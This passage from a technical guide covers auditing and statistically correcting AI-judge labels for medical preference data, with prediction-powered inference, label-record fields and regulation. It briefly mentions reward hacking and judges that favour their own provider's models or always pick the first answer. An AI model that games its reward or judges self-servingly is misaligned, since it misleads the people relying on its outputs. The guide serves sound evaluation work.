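The dangerous categories should come from the severity scale and the experts' knowledge. They might include drug interactions, children's doses, pregnancy and suicidal thoughts in medicine, and filing deadlines in law. The team should identify items in these categories from the question, the patient's record and both responses, preferably with a program, since a model may miss the same dangers that the judge misses.

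Compulsory review covers only the dangers the team has thought of, so the team also needs random audits. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) shows why the items audited have to be chosen at random. In one test, all the LLM judges failed together on about 8% of the items. The method's overall estimates still had valid error limits because those limits relied on the random human checks, not on the judges' accuracy.

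However, a small audit is unlikely to find a rare critical miss. Suppose a team keeps 7,000 labels, ten of which are critical misses that the other two routes failed to catch. If experts check 300 labels at random, they have only about a 35% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the team knows that all ten are among the 1,000 items that mention a medicine, checking 300 of those at random raises the chance to about 97%.

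In practice the team won't know where the misses are, so it should audit riskier items more heavily but give every kept label some chance of an audit, and record that chance for each item, as with an enriched reference set. The experts should not know whether an item was sent to them because of a low score, a dangerous category or an audit, since they may read it more leniently if they know the judge was confident.

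The team should also decide in advance what to do when an audit finds a critical miss. Correcting that one label is not enough, because the judge has probably made the same mistake elsewhere. If a pharmacist finds that the judge overlooked an interaction between warfarin and a herbal remedy, the team should search the kept labels for other questions about herbal remedies, have experts relabel them, and send all such questions to an expert from then on.

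## Correcting overall results with a small expert sample

Sometimes a team needs only an overall result, not the individual wrong labels that compulsory review and audits are meant to find. A hospital choosing between two chatbots, for example, may want to know what share of each one's answers pharmacists would accept. The team can combine thousands of labels from an AI judge with a few hundred from experts to correct the judge's overall estimate without finding out which labels are wrong. This correction doesn't protect a patient who receives a dangerous answer or fix labels used to train a reward model.

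Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that a judge that agrees with experts 95% of the time can still overstate or understate a system's score by five percentage points. If it overstates one system's score and understates another's, it can put them in the wrong order unless their true scores differ by more than ten points.

### Correcting for known error rates

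Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers. Its sensitivity, which in this case is the share of acceptable answers it accepts, is 0.95. Its specificity, the share of unacceptable answers it rejects, is 0.60. The answers it accepts are a mixture of acceptable ones and unacceptable ones that it missed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

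true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73

Experts would therefore accept about 73% of the answers. The judge's total is too high because the judge wrongly accepts about 1,090 answers and wrongly rejects only about 360. For a chatbot with a true acceptance rate above 89%, the same judge's total would be too low, because there would be few bad answers to accept by mistake.

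The judge also makes systems look more alike than they are. If its error rates are the same for two chatbots, a true difference of 10 points appears as 5.5 points.

### Why the interval has to include the error rates

In practice, the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from expert labels. Suppose pharmacists label a random 200 of the 10,000 answers.

| | Experts accept | Experts reject |
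|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 133 | 24 |
| Judge rejects | 7 | 36 |

Sensitivity is 133/140 = 0.95 and specificity is 36/60 = 0.60, but 60 answers are too few to measure specificity precisely. The corrected rate would be 67% if the true specificity were 0.50, and 77% if it were 0.70.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. Apart from small adjustments for small samples, their variance is

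variance = [p(1 − p)/N + t² × s(1 − s)/a + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/b] / (s + c − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate among *N* model labels, *t* is the corrected rate, *s* is the sensitivity measured on *a* acceptable answers, and *c* is the specificity measured on *b* unacceptable ones. In the example, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 81%. If the team treated the error rates as known, it would report 71% to 74%, which is far too narrow. Having the judge label more answers would barely narrow the interval, because the first term contributes only about 3% of the variance.

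Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 model labels and 200 expert labels. Intervals calculated from the judge's labels alone almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The correction is especially fragile when the team is estimating how often something rare happens. Suppose a judge flags 4% of answers as dangerous, catches 90% of the dangerous ones, and correctly passes 97% of the safe ones. The corrected rate of dangerous answers is 0.01/0.87, or about 1.1%. If the judge correctly passed 98% of safe answers, the corrected rate would be 2.3%, and if it passed 96%, zero. A few hundred expert labels are too few to distinguish these cases reliably.

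### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It measures the judge's average error on the expert sample and adjusts the total by that amount:

estimate = average model label on all items + average of (expert label − model label) on the expert sample

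An accepted answer counts as 1 and a rejected one as 0. In the sample of 200, the pharmacists accepted 140 answers and the judge accepted 157, so the average difference (pharmacists minus judge) is −17/200 = −0.085. The corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.085 = 0.715, or 71.5%. This works for any kind of error the judge makes, because its average error in a random sample is a fair estimate of its average error on all the answers.

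If the judge is poor, its labels can add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives them less weight when they follow the expert labels less closely. With yes-or-no labels, the team can get almost the same result by estimating the experts' acceptance rate separately for the answers the judge accepted and those it rejected:

0.80 × 133/157 + 0.20 × 7/43 = 0.71

The methods give the following results for the example.

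| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 10,000 labels alone | 80% | 79% to 81% |
| 200 expert labels alone | 70% | 64% to 76% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 73% | 65% to 81% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 71.5% | 66% to 77% |
| Weighted version | 71% | 66% to 76% |

Correcting a judge's results for its sensitivity and specificity often gives a wider confidence interval than using the expert labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to give a narrower interval, even in the most favourable case, a true rate of 50%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

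Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than correcting by sensitivity and specificity, unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using human labels for a random 10% of each set (fewer than 50 votes). The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with the weighted version of prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 points with the sensitivity and specificity correction. A 76-point interval is too wide to help anyone choose a chatbot, and even a 27-point interval is too wide to separate two similar ones.

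### How much expert work the judge saves

The saving depends on the correlation between the model's labels and the experts'. With unlimited model labels, the weighted version makes each expert label worth up to

1 / (1 − correlation²)

labels used alone. A correlation of 0.3 gives 1.1, 0.7 gives about 2, and 0.9 gives about 5. In the example the correlation is 0.61, which gives 1.6, so the 200 expert labels are worth about 317. At $500 an hour and ten minutes per label, the judge saves almost $10,000.

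High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. A judge that accepts nearly every answer can agree with lenient experts most of the time, but if it chooses its few rejections at random, the correlation is zero and its labels don't reduce the number of expert labels needed.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to plan how many expert labels to collect. Suppose a study would need 200 expert labels without a judge, and the squared correlation is 0.70. Adding 2,000 model labels reduces that to 65, but no number of model labels can reduce it below 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60. Kim criticises the common practice of using expert labels to validate a judge and then discarding them. Kim instead keeps the expert labels as the main evidence and uses model labels to reduce how many are needed.

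With very few expert labels, the weighted version can be worse than using no judge, because the team has to estimate the right weight from those same labels and a bad estimate adds error. *PPI++* presented its intervals as always improving on those from expert labels alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that this holds only for large samples. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert labels. This threshold is about 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. Mani and colleagues also found that the usual version tends to give intervals that are too narrow. Choosing the weight for each half of the expert labels from the other half avoids this problem but requires a somewhat higher correlation.

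### The limit when the judge is no better than the system

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can save at most half of the expert labels under these conditions:

- The expert and the judge both give yes-or-no labels.
- The expert labels are a random sample.
- The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the experts accept the system's answers.

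The last condition formalizes the case where the judge is no better than the system it judges. It limits the squared correlation to 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of expert labels, however many answers it labels. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, but only for prediction-powered inference.

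The comparison between the judge and the system makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If a pharmacist has already listed the facts an answer must contain, judging can be much easier and the savings can be larger.

A judge outside these conditions may still save few expert labels. The judge in the worked example agrees with the pharmacists on 84.5% of answers, and the pharmacists accept only about 71% of answers, so the limit doesn't apply. Even so, adding its labels makes each expert label only as informative as 1.6 expert labels used alone. For preference labels, if two systems each win half the time and the judge is equally accurate whichever one wins, the judge must be right on more than 85% of pairs to save more than half of the expert labels.

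In Dorner and colleagues' tests, using AI labels rarely cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, with experts as the reference, the reduction was always less than half. On a multiple-choice test, it exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

### Choosing which answers the experts label

Later research has looked for further savings by choosing the expert sample more carefully. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends a simple starting point: sorting all the answers into about ten groups by the judge's score, having experts label a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and averaging the results with each group weighted by its size. This method uses the judge's scores only to organise the sample. Adding the best correction of the kind used in prediction-powered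 inference reduced the average squared error by only another 1% to 5% in the paper's main tests.

A team can also use a first batch of expert labels to decide where to collect more. This reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On preference data, it helped in one of eight cases. For high-stakes work, a sampling plan fixed in advance is safer unless the team can check that its intervals are reliable.

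These methods change how precise an estimate a given number of expert labels gives, but they don't refute Dorner and colleagues' result, because it assumes a simple random sample. When Dorner and colleagues tried prediction-powered inference within groups, it was rarely more precise than ordinary sampling from the same groups with twice as many expert labels.

### When the expert sample is not random

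Prediction-powered inference can give a badly wrong estimate if the expert sample contains too many difficult or dangerous answers. Suppose the team uses a reference set with 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable answers. The same judge would accept 95 of the first group and 40 of the second, or 67.5% of the set, when only 50% is acceptable. Subtracting this 17.5-point error from 80% gives 62.5%, which is about ten points too low.

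The correction by sensitivity and specificity would still give 73%, because it uses the judge's accuracy on acceptable and unacceptable answers separately. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its wider intervals. But it works only if the judge is as accurate on each kind of answer in the reference set as on ordinary answers of that kind. If the unacceptable answers in the set contain obvious planted errors, the judge's specificity will look too high.

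A team can oversample difficult items and still use prediction-powered inference if it knows each item's chance of selection. An item with a one in ten chance then counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be chosen. This weighting can't help if some items had no chance of selection, as when experts label only the answers on which the judge was least confident. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method that favours items on which the model is likely to be wrong but chooses 10% of the sample uniformly, so every item has some chance.

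### When the judge treats two systems differently

Using the same judge error rates to correct two systems' results can create a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose a second chatbot also has a true rate of 73%, but its bad answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity is only 0.40. The judge accepts about 85% of its answers. If the team corrects that figure using the first chatbot's specificity of 0.60, it gets 83% and concludes that the second chatbot is ten points better. The same can happen if a judge favours models from its own provider.

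Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in biology questions from a multiple-choice test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction increased the error, and the result still looked conclusive.

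The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model gave an interval that ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The weighted version of prediction-powered inference, also with separate expert labels for each model, estimated that Gemma was 15 points ahead. Gemma was in fact ahead, but the interval of 6 to 24 points did not contain the true difference.

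A team comparing systems should therefore have experts label answers from each one, even though this doubles the number of labels for two systems. Finding no clear difference in the judge's error rates between systems isn't enough to justify using the same rates for both. Fiedler found no clear difference on mathematics questions, and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

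If the judge's accuracy depends on something the team can measure, such as answer length, the team can correct the results for short and long answers separately and then combine them, as Lee and colleagues suggest. Each group then needs enough expert labels of its own.

### When the experts are wrong

All these methods estimate what the experts would have said if they had labelled every answer. Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human labels as the truth and assume that the team has already settled any disagreements.

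Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are really acceptable, and pharmacists accept all of those plus a tenth of the others because of an outdated guideline. The corrected total will then approach 73%. Collecting more labels from the same pharmacists narrows the interval around 73% until it excludes the true rate of 70%. If the team has estimated the experts' error rates from confirmed answers, it can calculate how much those errors could change the total.

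## What to record for the people who use the labels later

A hospital downloads 10,000 pairs of answers to medical questions, each labelled with the preferred answer, to find out whether it can trust its own model judge. Pharmacists labelled 1,000 of the pairs, and another model labelled the other 9,000. The hospital's judge agrees with 94% of the other model's labels but only 74% of the pharmacists'. Because the file doesn't record who gave each label, the hospital sees only the overall agreement of 92%, which looks good enough.

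The team that made the file could have prevented the mistake by adding one column. Most of what later users need is just as easy to save during labelling, but hard to recover afterwards. For example, if a developer withdraws the model that acted as judge, nobody can use it to judge the pairs again in the other order.

### What each label needs

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
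| Who or what gave the label, with each expert's field and a code in place of a name | Users compare a judge with another model and think they have compared it with experts |
| Model version, prompt and date | Users apply one judge's calibration results to another judge's labels |
| The result in each order of the responses | A judge that always picks the first answer looks merely undecided |
| The confidence score, the method behind it and what it predicts | Users mistake the chance that one pharmacist agrees for the chance that the label is true |
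| Each expert's vote and reason | A two-to-one split looks unanimous |
| Review status, the reason for any review and the item's chance of selection | Users treat a sample of unusually hard cases as typical |
| Risk category | Users can't find the dangerous pairs to check them separately |

The model's label and the experts' votes need separate fields. If a pharmacist's correction overwrites the model's label, later users can't work out how often the model was wrong. A complete record for the warfarin question might look like this:

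| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Pair 4217: ibuprofen for a sore knee while on warfarin. A warns against it, B recommends it |
| Material shown | Question, medication list and both responses |
| Model label | A. Judge version 2.1, prompt 3, 14 October 2026 |
| Probability for A in each order | 0.90 with A first, 0.40 with A second |
| Confidence | 0.65, the average over both orders, as an estimate of the chance that one pharmacist would prefer A. Not calibrated for drug interactions |
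| Expert votes | Pharmacists P07, P12 and P31 all chose A and marked B as seriously harmful |
| Experts' reason | B raises the risk of serious bleeding |
| Final label | A, from the expert votes |
| Review | Compulsory because of the risk category, so the chance of selection was 100%. The pharmacists did not see the judge's label |
| Risk category | Drug interaction |
| Permitted uses | Training and testing |

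Someone who needs test data can take the pharmacists' votes from this record and ignore the judge. Someone studying the judge can see that it picked the first answer both times.

### What belongs in the dataset's documentation

The documentation for the dataset as a whole should include how many experts labelled how many pairs, their qualifications, how the team chose the pairs and how often the experts agreed with each other. It should also list accuracy and calibration separately for each risk category, because an acceptable average can hide dangerously poor results in one category.

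The documentation should describe critical misses as well as count them. Users can calculate an upper limit on the true miss rate from a count, such as three misses in 300 dangerous pairs. If they also know that all three misses involved herbal remedies, they can send questions about those remedies to a pharmacist.

The team should list the uses it tested, such as training a reward model on English questions about adults' medicines, and the uses it doesn't support. It helps to separate uses that failed a test from uses that nobody tested. Users need a different judge or an expert for children's doses if the judge failed on them, but if nobody tested the judge in Spanish, a user could have Spanish-speaking pharmacists label a few hundred pairs to test it.

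Labels and scores also go out of date. A new version of the judge has to be calibrated again, but the labels already in the file don't change. A new treatment guideline can make old labels wrong, including the experts', even if the judge stays the same. The documentation could therefore state that the scores apply only to one model version and prompt, and that a pharmacist should recheck a sample of the labels by a fixed date or as soon as the warfarin guideline changes.

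### What existing preference datasets disclose

MultiPref, the dataset used in Miranda's HyPER experiments, keeps both human and model labels for the same pairs, so users can measure how the two differ. *Whose Gold?* could compare crowd and expert majorities only because MultiPref also keeps those two groups' labels separate.

Another dataset, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), keeps two kinds of label in separate parts. According to Radharapu and colleagues, one part has about 10,200 human preferences between answers from 20 models, in 121 languages. The other has about 12,700 pairs of answers from five tests of subjects such as mathematics and coding, with the correct answer in each pair labelled as the better one.

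Keeping the correctness pairs separate from the human preferences matters for confidence scores. For a Qwen judge with 32 billion parameters, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.108 on the correctness pairs and 0.194 on the human preferences. Repeated sampling showed the opposite pattern, with an ECE of 0.145 on correctness and 0.083 on preferences. If someone merged the two parts without the column that distinguishes them, users couldn't tell which method suited which labels.

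The source of a label can also depend on what is being judged. A user who removed the AI labels from Bai and colleagues' training data would lose 57% of the comparisons, including every one about harmlessness.

### Training on uncertain labels

Users who train a reward model don't have to round a soft label to a plain choice. If q is the probability that A is better, the loss is

loss = −q × log sigmoid(rA − rB) − (1 − q) × log sigmoid(rB − rA)

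When q = 1, only the first term remains, and it is the ordinary loss for a plain choice of A. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap, rA − rB, is sigmoid(rA − rB) − q. The loss is therefore lowest when sigmoid(rA − rB) = q, which means

rA − rB = ln(q / (1 − q))

For q = 0.7, the loss is lowest when the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Training widens smaller gaps and narrows larger ones. Even at the best gap the loss is 0.61, so a high loss on uncertain pairs doesn't mean that training has failed.

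Weighting keeps the plain choice but multiplies its loss by a number that depends on the confidence, q. One simple weight is 2q − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss (q = 0.5), 0.4 for q = 0.7 and 1 for certainty (q = 1). The table shows how strongly each method pushes the gap towards A.

| Current score gap | Plain choice | Weight of 0.4 | Soft label of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
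| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.25 |

At first, the weighted label and the soft label widen the reward gap between the two responses at the same rate. The weighted label keeps widening it, while the soft label stops when the predicted preference probability reaches 0.85 and would narrow a gap of 3. Weighting reduces an uncertain pair's influence compared with other pairs, but it doesn't train the reward model to predict a weak preference.

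The evidence is better for soft labels than for weighting. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, soft labels worked much better than plain choices, although the team had to clamp the labels when the judge reasoned before choosing. Radharapu and colleagues argue that giving uncertain labels less weight makes training more efficient and stops noisy labels from causing reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit errors in its reward. However, their experiments measured calibration, not the quality of models trained on the labels.

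The choice may matter more in direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as highly sensitive to noisy data because the language model overfits the pairs it receives, whereas a separate reward model can smooth out some of the noise. Direct preference optimisation and reward model training use the same form of loss, so users can put soft labels into either.

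#### How filtering removes the hard cases

Filtering deletes every label below a confidence threshold. The remaining labels are usually more accurate, but they can underrepresent the questions that matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs concern drug interactions. The judge scores 800 of the 900 other pairs at 0.9 or higher, but only 20 of the 100 interaction pairs. Filtering at 0.9 leaves 820 pairs, and the share about interactions falls from 10% to 2.4%.

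Some of the 20 remaining pairs may also be mislabelled. If the judge was confidently wrong on eight of them, the reward model has only 12 correct examples to learn from. The filter has also deleted the warfarin pair in the example record because the judge's confidence was only 0.65, even though its label was right.

Uncertain labels in a dangerous category should go to an expert instead of being deleted. Miranda's results give some support for replacing selected AI labels with human ones. The mixed labels improved scores on RewardBench, and they also improved results by 2% to 3% on other tests, where the reward model picked the best of several responses.

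None of these methods corrects a confident mistake. If the judge prefers the ibuprofen recommendation with a confidence of 0.97, a soft label sets a target gap of about 3.5 in the wrong direction, weighting gives the label 94% of its full influence, and filtering keeps it. Users can still look for such labels if the file records the risk category and shows which items an expert has reviewed.

### Telling users how far to trust a label

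The documentation should name the datasets used to test a judge's confidence scores, because users can't tell this from a score of 0.9 alone. Radharapu and colleagues measured the stated confidence of a judge from the J1 family, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further trained for judging. Its ECE was 0.007 on RewardBench, 0.213 on the correctness part of PPE and 0.263 on JudgeBench. RewardBench is easier, and a judge that is nearly always confident looks well calibrated on questions it nearly always gets right. ECE also varies with the width of the score groups, so the documentation should give that width, which was 0.1 in this study.

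A tested range is more useful. In the earlier calibration example, the range for labels with a score of 0.9 would be 84% to 89% on ordinary questions and 47% to 71% on safety-critical ones. Users can see that the safety-critical labels are less reliable and, from the wider range, that the estimate rests on fewer checks. They still have to decide which uses are acceptable when the range is 47% to 71%.

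A plain category can settle that for them, as long as the team ties it to a permitted use.

| Category | Permitted use |
|---|---|
| Confirmed by experts | Training and testing |
| Model label that met the team's limit on this kind of question | Training only |
| Model label that failed the limit, or that nobody tested | None until an expert has checked it |

A category such as "confirmed" or "tested" depends on how serious the team considers an error to be. A hospital that considers a critical miss ten times as serious as the team does may need a stricter limit, which it can't work out from the category alone. The file should therefore show the category first and keep the score and test results for users who need them. Experts reviewing a label should still see none of these until they have recorded their own judgement.

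### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires suitable practices for managing the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems, according to the European Commission's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026. These practices must cover the data's origin, annotation and labelling, possible biases, gaps, and assumptions about what the data should measure. The data must also be representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". According to the Commission, Annex IV adds that the technical documentation should describe labelling procedures where relevant.

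These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets two starting dates, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains which fields the dates affect.

| Starting date | Examples of systems |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Creditworthiness, risk and pricing in life and health insurance, administration of justice |
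| 2 August 2028 | AI in products such as medical devices |

The rules apply to a system that was on the market before its compliance date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The Commission can also limit these duties for AI in some products where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

A company that trains a high-risk system on preference labels would probably have to include them, since they are training data. But Article 10 doesn't mention preference labels, model judges or confidence scores, and it doesn't require anyone to mark which labels came from experts. And a general chatbot doesn't count as high-risk just because a patient asks it about warfarin.

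Article 10 covers developing a high-risk system, not publishing a dataset, so the hospital's downloaded file could lack every field in the example record without breaking it. Under the European Union's amended rules, suppliers of tools, services or components for such a system must agree in writing what information they will provide. The rules don't name datasets, and they exempt most suppliers who offer these things to the public under a free and open-source licence.

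The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including those that use AI. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft of non-binding guidance on what companies should submit for review. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

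The FDA's draft guidance defines a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about each patient, case or record. It recommends that companies explain how they established the standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians set the standard, the company should give their number and qualifications, the information they saw, the rules for blinding and settling disagreements, and how much their judgements varied. Annotators should work independently, and the company should have a plan for correcting wrong annotations. The company should also give the device's users its performance in important subgroups, confidence intervals and known limitations.

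These recommendations cover much of what a preference dataset needs, but don't fit it perfectly. A reference standard records a patient's true condition, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, while a preference label records which of two answers is better. The draft's advice on annotation could apply if a company used preference labels to develop a device, but it doesn't mention them or specify when a model may replace a clinician. The draft also recommends that companies explain any synthetic data, but it mainly describes such data as artificial patient data, so it is unclear whether a model's label on a real answer counts as synthetic.

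Newer FDA work has not settled the question. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on 18 August 2026. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that it contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. Some medical software will also reach doctors without FDA review, and Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* suggests that a January 2026 policy change probably allows more AI tools that support clinical decisions to do so.

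The FDA's guidance doesn't cover labels for legal or financial advice. For now, a hospital, bank or law firm that wants to know which labels came from experts will usually have to require that information in its contract with the supplier.
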